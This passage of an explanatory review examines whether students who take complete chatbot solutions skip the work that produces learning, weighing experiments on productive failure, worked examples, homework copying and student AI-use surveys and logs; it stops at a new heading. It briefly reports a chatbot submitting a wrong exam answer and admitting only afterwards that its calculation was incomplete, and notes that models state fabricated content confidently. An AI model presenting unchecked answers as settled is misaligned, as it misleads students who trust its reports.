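# Overreliance on AI answers in students: do full solutions from chatbots replace the work that produces learning?

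## What is the concern about students and full AI solutions?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT can now give a complete step-by-step solution to almost any exercise from school or the early years of university. Education researchers worry that students who take a full solution before solving the problem themselves skip the work that produces learning. They also worry that students copy wrong solutions. The evidence on how much harm follows is mixed. Some experiments find that students who used a chatbot score lower on later tests, others find no difference, and a few find that these students learn more.

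A typical exercise from a first algebra course illustrates the concern. A cinema sells 120 tickets, at 9 euros for adults and 5 euros for children, and takes in 880 euros. How many adult tickets did it sell?

Anna, working alone, writes 9a + 5c = 880 and gets stuck because one equation isn't enough to find two unknowns. After some minutes she sees that the number of children must be 120 − a, writes 9a + 5(120 − a) = 880, and simplifies it to 4a = 280, which gives 70 adults. Ben gets stuck at the same place and asks a chatbot for a hint. It asks him how many tickets are child tickets if a of them are adult tickets, and he finishes the problem himself. Clara pastes the problem into the chatbot and copies out the reply.

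All three hand in the same written solution, and the teacher gives them full marks. A week later, they take a test with a problem about a farmer whose 40 hens and goats have 116 legs in total. As in the cinema problem, the useful step is to write one unknown in terms of the other. Anna has found that step herself once, Ben has found it with a hint, and Clara has at most seen it. Clara won't necessarily do worst. If she read the solution closely, it served as a worked example, a solved problem that a student studies to learn the method. Anna's time being stuck helped her only if it was what psychologists call productive struggle, effort that improves later learning.

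Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited adults online for an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants practised fraction problems, some with a chatbot and some without, and then everyone solved three more problems without AI. People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers got 65% of those last problems right, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the group that never had a chatbot. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these figures can't show that asking for answers caused the lower score.

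If Clara copied without reading, she was outsourcing, which means having the AI do the assignment rather than using it to understand the material. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) make nearly the same distinction between "automation" and "augmentation", and they needed students' chat logs to tell the two apart.

Outsourcing is one case of cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, use that term for any physical action that lowers the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. Offloading is often sensible. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that it can cut memory errors in experimental tasks to a tenth or less. But a reminder only has to get someone to an appointment, while a teacher who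 asks how many adults went to the cinema wants students to work through the steps and has no need for the answer itself. A review by Microsoft (2025) contrasts industry, which first looked to AI tools for productivity, with educators, who have different priorities.

### Assisted performance and the unaided test

Assisted performance is how well a student does on a task while the AI is available. An unaided test is one the student takes without AI, and it is the measure of learning that matters here. Clara's homework shows her assisted performance, and the hens-and-goats problem is her unaided test.

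Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that performance during practice is often an unreliable guide to learning, which they define as changes that last and carry over to new situations. In one classic experiment, rats that found no food in a maze for ten days made as many errors as rats that never got any. When food appeared on day 11, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food all along, so they had been learning the maze without showing it. Performance can also overstate learning. Practising one thing repeatedly in a single block usually improves results in that session, while spreading the practice out usually improves what people retain.

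A gain in students' work with AI help isn't enough to predict how they will do on a test without it. In a Turkish trial with nearly a thousand high school students, described by The Hechinger Report, students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly but then scored 17% worse on the test. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026), students learning to write proofs earned higher homework scores if they had earlier access to AI support, but there was no significant difference on the exam without AI. Contractor and Reyes found that undergraduates submitted better essays with AI and also did better on unaided tests, both the same day and a week later.

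In the experiment reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better in a game while the AI was helping tended to do worse once it was gone (a correlation of −0.31, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one).

In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) discuss a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 studies and found that ChatGPT and similar tools had a large benefit for students' "academic performance". They think this result probably reflects success on the task at hand. They argue that to show learning, researchers need retention tests, which are given after a delay, and transfer tests, which use new problems.

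### Two kinds of overreliance

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the common definition of overreliance as adopting a wrong AI output or delegating to AI when delegating is undesirable. A student can do one of these without doing the other.

Clara's copied solution was right, but she missed the practice of working it out. Suppose instead that the chatbot had made an error when multiplying out the bracket and had written 9a + 600 − a = 880. That gives 8a = 280 and so 35 adults, a whole number that looks reasonable. Checking it against the problem reveals the error, since 35 adults and 85 children would have paid only 740 euros instead of 880. If Clara copies the solution unchecked, she loses the mark and may repeat the error in the test.

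Researchers can measure lost practice with an unaided test, but to count accepted errors they must know when the AI was wrong and record how often people accepted its answer. Much of the research on human decisions with AI advice looks only at errors. For example, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, Clara did not over-rely on the AI, because her answer of 70 was correct. A chatbot that never erred would eliminate the accepted errors but not the lost practice. Students might even practice less if they saw less reason to think a problem through.

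### What chatbots add to older kinds of help

Students copied homework long before 2022, but the help available then often left them some of the work. An answer key covers only the exercises in its book and often gives just the final number, so the student has to find the steps. A search engine may turn up a similar problem, but the student still has to see what the two have in common. A human tutor can help with any problem, but a good one sometimes holds back. Education researchers call the tension between giving help and withholding it the assistance dilemma, and *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) discusses it for chatbots. Current AI systems answer instantly and, as Liu and colleagues point out, rarely refuse. In their experiment, a participant could type "answer?" and get the solution.

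A chatbot can also be wrong without showing it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. For *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) gave several chatbots South Korea's university entrance exam. The free version of Perplexity, for example, chose a wrong option for the area of a triangle inside a prism and stated only afterwards that it had submitted the answer without completing a reliable calculation.

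People raised similar concerns about calculators. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing speed in mental arithmetic is a narrow loss that a highly reliable tool makes up for, while language models affect reasoning, writing and judgement all at once and are not yet reliable across them. Their point about reliability is now dated for school mathematics, but their point about breadth still applies. A calculator would have divided 280 by 4 for Clara but would not have given her the expression 120 − a.

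Chatbots have become much more reliable at mathematics very quickly. According to *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, no AI could reliably solve elementary word problems as of May 2023. In the Turkish trial that autumn, the chatbot was right about half the time. Its arithmetic was wrong in 8% of cases and, more seriously, its method was wrong in 42%. Two years later, models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026). *LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new Chinese high school papers that were very unlikely to have been in their training data. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 35% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 87% for Claude Opus 4.6. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had answered all 46 mathematics questions in Jung's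 test correctly.

Chatbots still fall short in some cases, mostly with cheaper tools and messier inputs. Free ChatGPT got 32 of Jung's 46 questions right, marked 12 as unconfirmed and gave only two wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues supplied questions with complicated layouts as full-page images, similar to a student's photo of a worksheet, accuracy fell to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may have closed much of that gap too, since Opus 5.5 worked from page images in Jung's test after the formulas in the file came through garbled.

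All this affects how much we can learn from the early studies about students now. Turkish students who copied from a chatbot that was wrong half the time lost practice and also took in faulty methods, and we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall in their test scores. Liu and colleagues gave their chatbot the correct solutions in advance, so wrong answers can hardly explain the lower scores they found.

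### How researchers measure the effect

The simplest study, comparing the marks of students who use chatbots with those of students who don't, would be nearly useless because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, struggling students may use chatbots more often, or keen students may.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the chatbot at random. With enough participants, ability and motivation are roughly equal in both groups, so a later difference in scores is probably due to the chatbot. The result also depends on what the control group, which doesn't have the chatbot, does instead. Contractor and Reyes point out that some trials compare AI with ordinary study and others with a demanding alternative such as active learning in class, so a chatbot can look good in one comparison and poor in the other.

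The fraction experiment assigned access to the chatbot at random, so it is fair to compare the average score on the unaided problems for everyone with access (71%) with the control group's (77%). Comparing participants by how they used the chatbot is less reliable. Those who had access but reported not using it scored 89%, 12 points above the control group, which also had no AI. Not using a chatbot is unlikely to raise scores that much, so these participants were probably stronger or more determined to begin with, even though a short pretest of three easy problems had found no significant difference between the groups.

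Randomly assigned groups can also stop being comparable if researchers exclude participants afterwards. In an earlier version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. That removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the chatbot group, where weak participants could pass by asking for answers. The gap between the groups on the unaided problems was 17 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment and screened people before introducing the chatbot, the gap was 6 points.

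Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers convert differences in scores into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test. The control group's scores had an SD of about 26 points, so the effect was 0.28 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the group past about 11 of every 100 classmates. A week later the gap had fallen to 3.9 points, but this was still 0.21 SD because scores on the later test were less spread out. The 6-point loss in the fraction experiment was 0.20 SD. By convention, 0.2 SD is small and 0.8 SD is large, but a small loss after 15 minutes of practice doesn't mean the same as a small loss after a school year.

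A finding of "no significant difference" means that chance alone could easily have produced the gap, which doesn't show that there is no effect. In the game experiment, people who had practised with AI finished their unaided games 0.25 discs ahead on average, with a plausible range from 0.58 discs behind to 1.09 ahead, so the result fits either a modest loss or a modest gain.

Trials are usually short, and no one can randomly assign a whole country's students to grow up with or without chatbots. For longer periods, researchers often use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. Suppose that students who took up chatbots averaged 70 points before and 69 after, while students who did not went from 64 to 67. The users still score higher, but they fell by 1 point while the others rose by 3, so the estimated effect of chatbots is −4 points. This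 estimate relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without chatbots, which fails if, say, the users also took on more paid work that year.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares types of work rather than groups of people. It uses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform from the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, comparing problems by how easily students could hand them to a chatbot, and supervised work with unsupervised work. These records cover ordinary study on a larger scale than any trial has, but the researchers did not control who used AI, so they have to infer its effect from patterns in the data.

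## Does struggling with a problem teach more than reading its solution?

Psychologists were testing this question long before chatbots existed, and good experiments support both answers. Students who attempt a hard problem before being taught the method often understand the lesson better, but students who study solved problems often learn a new method faster than those who have to work it out. These results conflict less than they seem to because they come from different learners and different tests. In nearly all of the experiments, the students who struggled got an explanation afterwards and the students who read solutions also had to solve problems, so the experiments don't exactly match the case of Clara, who copied out a solution and stopped.

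### Trying a problem before the lesson

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, coined the term "productive failure" for lessons that begin with a problem students can't yet solve. The students first try to invent solutions from what they already know, often in groups, and most fail. The teacher then explains the standard method and compares it with the students' attempts.

In one of Kapur's problems, students see how many goals three footballers scored each year for 20 years and have to devise a number that shows who was the most consistent. The textbook answer is the standard deviation, which they have not yet learned. A student might subtract each player's worst year from his best, then notice that one unusual season can decide the result. When the teacher later explains why the standard deviation uses every year's distance from the average, this student knows what problem that solves. According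 to Kapur, the failed attempt brings relevant knowledge to mind and shows students what they are missing, so they know what to look for in the explanation.

In *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014), Kapur describes two randomised experiments in which some students worked on problems before the lesson and others had the lesson first. Both groups learned the procedure well, but the problem-first group understood the concept better and did better on unfamiliar problems. In the second experiment, another group examined other students' failed attempts before the lesson. They did better than the lesson-first group but not as well as students who had made their own attempts.

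Kapur later co-authored a meta-analysis that pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried problems before the lesson scored 0.36 SD higher on tests of understanding and transfer than those who had the lesson first, enough to move a middle-ranked student past about 14 of every 100 classmates. There was practically no difference (−0.03 SD) on tests of carrying out a procedure. The benefit was larger when the teacher's explanation built on the students' own attempts. Children in grades 2 to 5 did slightly better with the lesson first, perhaps because they knew too little to make useful attempts.

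About half of the comparisons did not assign students to groups at random, so those groups could have differed in other ways, such as having different teachers. The meta-analysis also gives an estimate of 0.87 SD that is meant to allow for unpublished studies. This estimate is less trustworthy because it uses only the statistically significant results, and it is odd for such a correction to more than double an effect.

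The main limitation in applying these experiments to students with chatbots is that both groups solved problems and had a lesson, and only the order differed. The results don't show that a student learns anything from being stuck on a problem all evening if nobody explains it afterwards.

### Difficulties that help after the lesson

Homework usually comes after the lesson, so research on desirable difficulties fits it better. Robert Bjork, who reviewed the evidence on performance and learning with Soderstrom, uses that term for conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone but improve what people retain. Examples include spacing practice out and mixing different types of problem.

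In 2007, Rohrer and Taylor taught 18 college students to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. Half of them practised one solid at a time, and the others got the same problems in mixed order. The one-at-a-time group got 89% right during practice, compared with 60% for the mixed group, but on a test a week later it got only 20% right, compared with 63%. The sample was very small, but Rohrer and other colleagues found the same pattern in a 2020 trial with 54 seventh-grade classes. Students whose worksheets mostly mixed the problem types scored 61% on a surprise test a month after practice ended, compared with 38% for students whose worksheets mostly grouped them by type.

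A student who does ten problems of one type knows the method before she reads the question. In a mixed set she has to decide which method fits, as she will in an exam. If a chatbot gives her the full solution, she doesn't have to make that decision. Bjork adds, however, that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner knows enough to overcome it.

People also tend to remember an answer better if they produced it than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. In experiments from 1978, Slamecka and Graf showed some people complete word pairs, such as "rapid" and "fast", and gave others only the first word and the initial letter of the second. Those who had to supply the second word remembered it better. Bertsch and colleagues later pooled 86 studies and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. A common explanation is that producing the word requires people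 to think about its meaning and its link to the first one. But remembering a word is very different from solving an equation, so this research suggests at most that Anna will remember the expression 120 − a in the cinema problem better because she came up with it.

Recalling something already learned also strengthens the memory, and teachers who use this deliberately call it retrieval practice. Roediger and Karpicke tested it in 2006 with 120 students, who read a short science passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they remembered, without feedback. After five minutes, those who had reread it recalled slightly more (81% against 75%), but after a week they recalled less (42% against 56%). The psychologists' explanation is that each successful recall makes the next one easier, whereas rereading mostly makes a text feel familiar.

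Much ordinary homework is partly retrieval practice, because students have to remember what the teacher did that morning. Learning and the Brain's *How to make sure homework really helps* points out that retrieval practice helps only students who do the thinking it requires. A student who didn't follow the lesson can't practise recalling it, so the case for reading a solution is much stronger for her.

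### The case for reading the solution

John Sweller, an educational psychologist, starts from the fact that working memory can hold only a few new items at once. He calls the demand on it cognitive load. A beginner facing the cinema problem has to keep track of two prices, the takings, the number of tickets, what the question asks and whatever she has tried so far. She may work backwards, asking what she needs to know to find a, and then what she needs to find that. This search can produce the right answer and still teach her little about the method, because it uses up her attention. A worked example removes the search, so she can attend to the pattern she will need next time, which here is writing one unknown in terms of the other.

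Sweller and Cooper published the classic experiments on the worked-example effect in 1985. In one, students learned to rearrange algebraic equations. One group alternated between studying a solved equation and solving a similar one, while the other solved every equation. On a later test with equations of the same type, the group that studied examples took about 44 seconds on average, compared with 78 for the other group, and made half as many errors. The advantage did not extend to equations with a different structure.

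A 2023 meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues pooled 55 studies of worked examples in mathematics and found an average benefit of 0.48 SD. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.36 SD for productive failure because the comparison groups were different. Researchers usually compare worked examples with solving problems, while Kapur's comparison group had a full lesson before any problems, and such a lesson often includes worked examples.

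Worked examples have less of an advantage over problem solving when students can get help with the problems. In McLaren, Lim and Koedinger's *When Is Assistance Helpful to Learning?* (2008), some students only solved problems with a computer tutor, while others alternated between tutored problems and worked examples. The students given examples did not learn more, but they took less time.

An experiment on college physics comes closer to a student asking a chatbot for help. In *Scaffolding Problem Solving with Annotated, Worked-Out Examples to Promote Deep Learning* (2006), Ringenberg and VanLehn compared two versions of a homework tutor. When a student asked for help, one version gave increasingly specific hints and the other showed a worked example with notes on its steps. The examples were at least as effective as the hints. According to LearnLab's *Ringenberg Examples-as-Help*, students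 with examples also solved fewer practice problems and spent less time on them, and both groups did better than students who had solved no homework problems. So seeing a complete solution does not necessarily harm learning. But these students still had to finish their homework after seeing one, and it came with notes written to teach the method.

### Who benefits, and what they do with the text

Worked examples help beginners most, and the benefit fades as they learn. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues demonstrated it in 2001 with trade apprentices who were learning to program industrial controllers. At first, apprentices who studied worked examples did better than those who solved problems. With more training the advantage disappeared, and eventually problem solving became the better way to learn. Someone who already knows the method gains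 little from reading it again. She has to check each line against what she would have done, and she misses a chance to practise.

*Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* describes a large body of evidence that worked examples help novices in particular, but its own experiment did not show this effect. The researchers compared worked examples, examples containing errors, problems solved with a computer tutor and ordinary problems. Worked examples took the least time and mental effort, but there was no sign that the most helpful material depended on students' prior knowledge.

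Research on another mathematics tutor points in the opposite direction. Students who were weak in mathematics learned more when the software took them through a problem one step at a time, while strong students learned more when they got the whole solution at once. These findings may be compatible with Kalyuga's, because the students who weren't given the whole solution got guided practice rather than a problem to solve alone. A weak student may also be unable to follow a solution that skips over what she doesn't know. So a beginner may learn more from reading a solution than from being stuck, but less than from working through the problem with someone who asks the next question.

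Students also differ in how they read solutions. In 1989, Chi and colleagues had a small group of college students think aloud as they studied the same worked examples in mechanics. The students who did well later solved 82% of the problems and had made about 15 explanatory remarks per example, while the others solved 46% and had made about three. Psychologists call this habit self-explanation, which means working out why each step follows and when it would apply. A student who does this with the cinema problem asks why 120 − a can represent the number of children, and notices that it works only because the problem gives the total number of tickets.

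Chi's study included very few students, and the better ones may have explained more because they already understood more. A later experiment by Chi and other colleagues supports the idea that explaining improves learning, since students learned more from a text when prompted to explain it. But prompts don't always help. Barbieri and colleagues found that adding them to worked examples had no extra benefit on average, possibly because students can answer a prompt without much thought.

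### When to give help and when to hold back

Teachers therefore have to decide how much help to give, a problem known as the assistance dilemma, which Koedinger and Aleven explored in experiments with computer tutors at Carnegie Mellon University. Help saves time and prevents errors, but students may absorb it passively. Without it, they have to produce the steps themselves, but they may flounder or give up. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* calls this "a central battleground of the education wars" and rejects the idea that research will prove one side right. It proposes looking for the level of help that best suits a particular goal and what a student already knows. The experiments by McLaren and colleagues suggest that this level is often in the middle.

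Together, the two traditions suggest that a chatbot's full solution helps a beginner more than a student who has already practiced. Suppose Clara has never seen a problem with two unknowns and can't start. Reading the solution would probably teach her more than an hour of guessing, as long as she works out why each step follows and then solves a similar problem alone. If she has already solved several such problems, reading the solution teaches her little and replaces the practice she would get from solving the problem herself.

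Attempting a problem before reading its solution should help a student who has some relevant knowledge. The solution then follows her attempt, as the teacher's explanation does in Kapur's lessons, and she can look for the point where her own equations stopped. In Kapur's lessons, the teacher compares the students' attempts with the correct method for them. A chatbot can do this only if she includes her attempt in the question. If she pastes in only the exercise, she will get the standard method. If she copies the solution without reading it, neither tradition gives any reason to expect her to learn the method, because she has neither searched for it nor studied it.

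Kapur and Sweller disagree mainly about beginners who haven't yet tried the problem. Kapur would have them try, and probably fail, before seeing the method, while Sweller would show them the method straight away. Kapur's approach has better evidence for older students when the aim is to understand a concept, but the order seems to matter little for practising a procedure. The advantage of trying first also seems to shrink as the material gets more complex, which fits Sweller's argument about working memory.

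The choice of unaided test therefore affects which approach looks better. The hens-and-goats problem has the same structure as the cinema problem, and Sweller and Cooper's examples helped with problems of that sort. An unfamiliar problem would give more of an advantage to students who had attempted the cinema problem before the explanation.

### What students did with ready answers before chatbots

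These expectations assume a student who wants to learn from the solution. Many students mainly want to finish, and tutoring software made that easy decades ago. The Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a program from Carnegie Mellon, offered hints in levels. Early hints were abstract, while the last one, which researchers call the bottom-out hint, left the student only to type in the answer. LearnLab's *Clicking through hints* describes students who clicked to the last hint too fast to read the others, then usually studied that one for some time and followed it. When Aleven and colleagues classified what students did in a geometry tutor, 72% of their actions counted as unproductive use of help. That figure includes avoiding help when it was needed, so overuse was only part of the problem.

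In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues used "gaming the system" to mean getting correct answers by exploiting the software's feedback and help. Gaming was linked to reduced learning much more strongly than any other off-task behaviour they observed. How often students gamed the system correlated with their final test scores as strongly as their prior knowledge did. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that between 10% and 40% of students did this at least some of the time, depending on the software. The correlations between gaming and learning can't separate the effect of skipping the work from the effect of whatever made students skip it, such as boredom or confusion.

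Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, doubted that going straight to the last hint was always abuse, because a student may be looking for a worked example and the tutor offers no quicker way to get one. They reanalysed the records of 39 geometry students to estimate how long each student typically thought about these hints. To estimate thinking before the student typed the answer, they took the time between the hint and the answer and subtracted about a second for typing. To estimate thinking afterwards, they compared the delay before the next step with the student's usual delay after steps completed without a last hint. They used medians because a few pauses were very long, up to 25 minutes.

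Students who spent longer thinking about final ("bottom-out") hints learned more. This thinking time correlated with the gain from the first test to the last at 0.48 among students who used the ordinary tutor, and at 0.41 among students who also had to justify their answers by citing a theorem. Total time on the tutor was a weaker predictor (0.23). Thinking time had almost no relation to scores on the first test, so it wasn't just a sign of already knowing more geometry. But the groups had usable data from only 18 and 19 students, and careful students may learn more for many other reasons. Having to justify answers did not lead students to spend longer on the hints, which is another reason to doubt that prompts alone change how people read. Later studies of bottom-out hints have had mixed results.

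The best evidence on copying comes from physics courses at MIT. In *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying* (2010), Palazzo, Lee and colleagues analysed records from an online homework system. They counted a problem as copied if the student submitted all the right answers in less time than an average student would need to read the question and type them (MIT News, *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds*). Most students copied less than 10% of their problems. Those who copied more than 30% failed the course over three times as often as the rest.

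The researchers found that copying problems with algebraic answers was associated with a decline of 2 standard deviations over the semester in students' relative scores on similar exam problems. Weak preparation doesn't explain this, because copiers had done about as well as other students on a test on the first day of class, according to The Tech's *MasteringPhysics copiers are more likely to fail 8.01T* (2010). But copiers started their homework much later. Two nights before the deadline, frequent copiers had finished about 15% of the assignment, while students who copied little had finished about half. Perhaps copiers put less effort into the whole course, and the copying was only a symptom of that.

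Copying had no significant relation to how much students learned about physics concepts, which counts against that explanation. Lee argues that the copying itself probably caused the decline, since copiers did learn the topics on which they hadn't copied. This is plausible, but if students learn concepts mainly in class and algebraic skill mainly at home, general laziness about homework would produce the same pattern. As MIT changed how it taught and graded these courses, copying fell from about 11% of problems to less than 3%, and the failure rate fell too. The changes included much more contact with teachers, which could have reduced failures by itself.

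The MIT results also show that the damage from copying can be narrow, since the copiers fell behind on calculation but kept up on concepts. Problem-first teaching, by contrast, improves understanding and makes little difference to procedures. The most likely explanation is that the copiers missed practice with methods they had already met in class. If so, a chatbot that does a student's homework may harm her fluency more than her grasp of the main ideas.

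Copying was much rarer in the first three weeks of the semester than later. Palazzo attributed this to the time students needed to "establish their networks". A student with a chatbot doesn't have this delay or depend on a classmate who has finished early.

Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang of Rutgers University studied 2,433 students in Glass's own psychology courses over eleven years. Students took a short online quiz after each lecture and later took exams in class on the same material, according to the Fordham Institute. The share of students who did worse on the exams than on the quizzes rose from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017. In the last two years of the study, Glass and Kang also asked students how they answered the quizzes, and in 2017 nearly 60% said they looked up the answers. These students were far more likely than the others to do worse on the exams than on the quizzes, typically by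 half a letter grade to a full one, according to Rutgers. Glass thinks that students who look up an answer soon forget both the question and the answer.

That would fit the research on retrieval practice, but the comparison overstates the evidence for it. Looking up answers raises a student's quiz score, which alone can lift it above her exam score even if she has learned just as much. Students also chose whether to look up answers, and Glass switched from a course on learning and memory to one on cognition partway through the study. The survey had no question about whether students had searched the internet or opened the textbook, so it can't show that new technology caused the change. Still, five years before ChatGPT, a good homework mark no longer predicted a good exam mark for many of these students.

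## How often do students ask for the whole answer?

Most students now use chatbots for schoolwork, and a minority say they sometimes hand in what the chatbot wrote. Asking for answers seems to be more common than handing them in. In records of real student conversations with chatbots, between half and nine tenths were requests for answers, depending on the chatbot and on what researchers counted as such a request. Neither the self-reports nor the records show directly how often students take a full solution before trying the problem.

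### What students say they do

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,017 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. Seventy percent said they used AI for schoolwork. Those who used AI then picked every way they used it from a list. A quarter said they got an answer and used it "as-is", 31% rewrote it to sound like them, and 35% fixed or improved it using what they knew. Altogether, 63% chose at least one of these three. But 77% chose at least one use that did not involve getting an answer, such as brainstorming or checking finished work, so at least 40% chose both kinds.

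About one in six of all the teenagers surveyed use answers unchanged. The question didn't measure how often they did this, so someone who copied one answer in September counts the same as someone who copies every night. Common Sense Media also asked all the teenagers what they usually do first when they are stuck. Only 10% turn to an AI tool, and another 12% search the internet with an AI summary available, while 25% try to work the problem out alone. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but they may miss students who paste in the exercise straight away, as Clara did with the cinema problem, because those students never get stuck.

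Other American surveys give slightly lower figures for overall use. Schwartz and Diliberti of the research organisation RAND surveyed 1,214 people aged 12 to 29 and found that 62% of students used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% in May, according to MeriTalk's *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules*. The increase came mainly from middle and high schools. Small (2026) reports in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’* that the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers and found that 54% used chatbots for schoolwork and 10% used them for most or all of it.

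*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates at British universities in December 2025. It found that 94% had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. The poll asked which uses students had "ever" tried. The most common were having a concept explained (61%) and summarising an article (49%). A quarter had included AI text in their work after editing it, and 12% had included AI text directly, up from 3% in 2024.

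These options suit essays better than mathematics. A student who asks a chatbot to explain an exercise may well get a full solution, and she would probably count herself among the 61%. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience*, O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues (2026) asked specifically about solutions. Half of the 53 Virginia Tech physics majors they surveyed, nearly all first-years, said they used AI to get solutions to problems at least once a week. Slightly more used it weekly for hints (60%) or conceptual explanations (58%). Their introductory physics course allowed AI for understanding concepts but not for completing graded homework. The group is small, but the share who got solutions weekly is not far from the result of the fraction experiment, where 61% of the people who had a chatbot said they mainly wanted answers.

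### What students type

Conversation logs don't depend on students' memory or honesty, but researchers have to interpret each message. A student who writes "Solve this" is asking for an answer, one who writes "Why can I write 120 − a for the children?" is asking for an explanation, and one who writes "I got 70 adults, is that right?" is checking their own work. Researchers label a sample of conversations themselves or have a language model do it.

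In the largest analysis, published in spring 2025, Anthropic studied 574,740 student conversations with its chatbot Claude from an 18-day period. Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching* explains that software sorted the conversations so that nobody had to read them. Anthropic classified each conversation as solving a problem or producing content, and as "direct" or "collaborative". Each of the four combinations accounted for 23% to 29% of conversations, and 47% of all conversations were direct, meaning the student sought an answer or content with little back-and-forth (The Decoder, *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*).

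Anthropic points out that many direct conversations serve learning, as when a student asks a conceptual question and is satisfied with the first reply. But a collaborative conversation can be a student going through a whole problem set by pasting in one question at a time. The 47% figure is therefore not a measure of outsourcing. The sample was also unusual, since 38.6% of the users studied computer science, compared with 5.4% of American students.

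In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) examined 500 conversations from university courses. They had a language model score every student message on a scale from seeking a solution to exploring the material, then classified each conversation. Four of the five chatbots guided students with hints, questions or practice. Of the conversations with these four, 66.5% were answer-seeking, 15.5% were exploratory and the rest were mixed. The fifth was an unrestricted assistant in a computer science course that encouraged students to use it for all their coursework. Of its conversations, 92% were answer-seeking and 2% were exploratory. The courses also differed in subject and assignments, so the guidance may explain only part of this gap.

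The labels are unreliable. Two experienced teachers sorted 100 of the conversations into the same three categories and agreed on only 59%. Homework was even harder to detect. In a medical sciences course, the software flagged 72% of conversations as related to an assignment, while human raters flagged only 7%. The conversations looked like homework because the tool in that course let students practise past exam questions and gave them feedback. The tool also had the lowest score of all for exploring the material, although students were using it as intended, for something close to retrieval practice.

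Kobler and colleagues conclude that students in courses with built-in AI often paste in assignment questions to get solutions. But their human raters saw no dependence on assignments in 81% of conversations across all the courses. The researchers suggest that students put homework questions into their own words, which would make them hard to recognise. That is possible, but then the 92% is evidence that students wanted answers, not that they were copying homework.

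Another approach is to examine what students hand in. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes nearly 7,500 applications to a master's programme in public policy at a large American university. Detection software flagged 56% of applicants in the latest admissions cycle for submitting at least one essay that was probably mostly written by AI. That is far above the 12% of British undergraduates who admit to including AI text directly. The comparison is loose, because applicants have different incentives from students doing coursework, detectors make mistakes, and some of these applicants probably edited the text. But it suggests that students underreport copying in surveys.

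### Why surveys and logs disagree

Surveys and logs disagree partly because surveys count students and logs count conversations. Suppose ten students use a chatbot in one week. Nine of them ask a single question about a concept, and Clara pastes in 21 exercises, each in a separate conversation. A survey would correctly find that 10% of the students asked for answers, and the log would correctly show that 70% of the conversations were requests for them.

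Students may also play down behaviour that looks bad. Only 10% of the teenagers in the Pew survey said they used chatbots for most or all of their schoolwork, but nearly 60% said that students at their school used them to cheat very or somewhat often, according to Small. Embarrassment could explain some of that gap, but a few students could also be cheating often enough for everyone else to notice. O'Brien and colleagues made their survey anonymous and left the room while students filled it in, but they still suspect that some students understated their use.

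Students also have practical reasons to be careful about what they report. In the RAND survey, students were more likely to regard getting answers as cheating than any other use of AI, and British undergraduates said the risk of being accused of cheating was one of their main reasons for avoiding AI. In Common Sense Media's survey, 35% of teenagers did not know or understand their school's rules on AI. Students who are unsure whether they are allowed to check an answer with AI may not report doing so, or may not think of it as using AI at all.

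Finally, one label can cover very different behaviour. "Getting an answer" in the teenagers' survey includes students who check the chatbot's solution against their own knowledge and correct it, and "answer-seeking" in the logs includes students testing themselves before an exam. Neither label shows whether the student had already tried the problem, which matters a great deal according to the research on productive failure and worked examples.

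### Do students adjust during a course?

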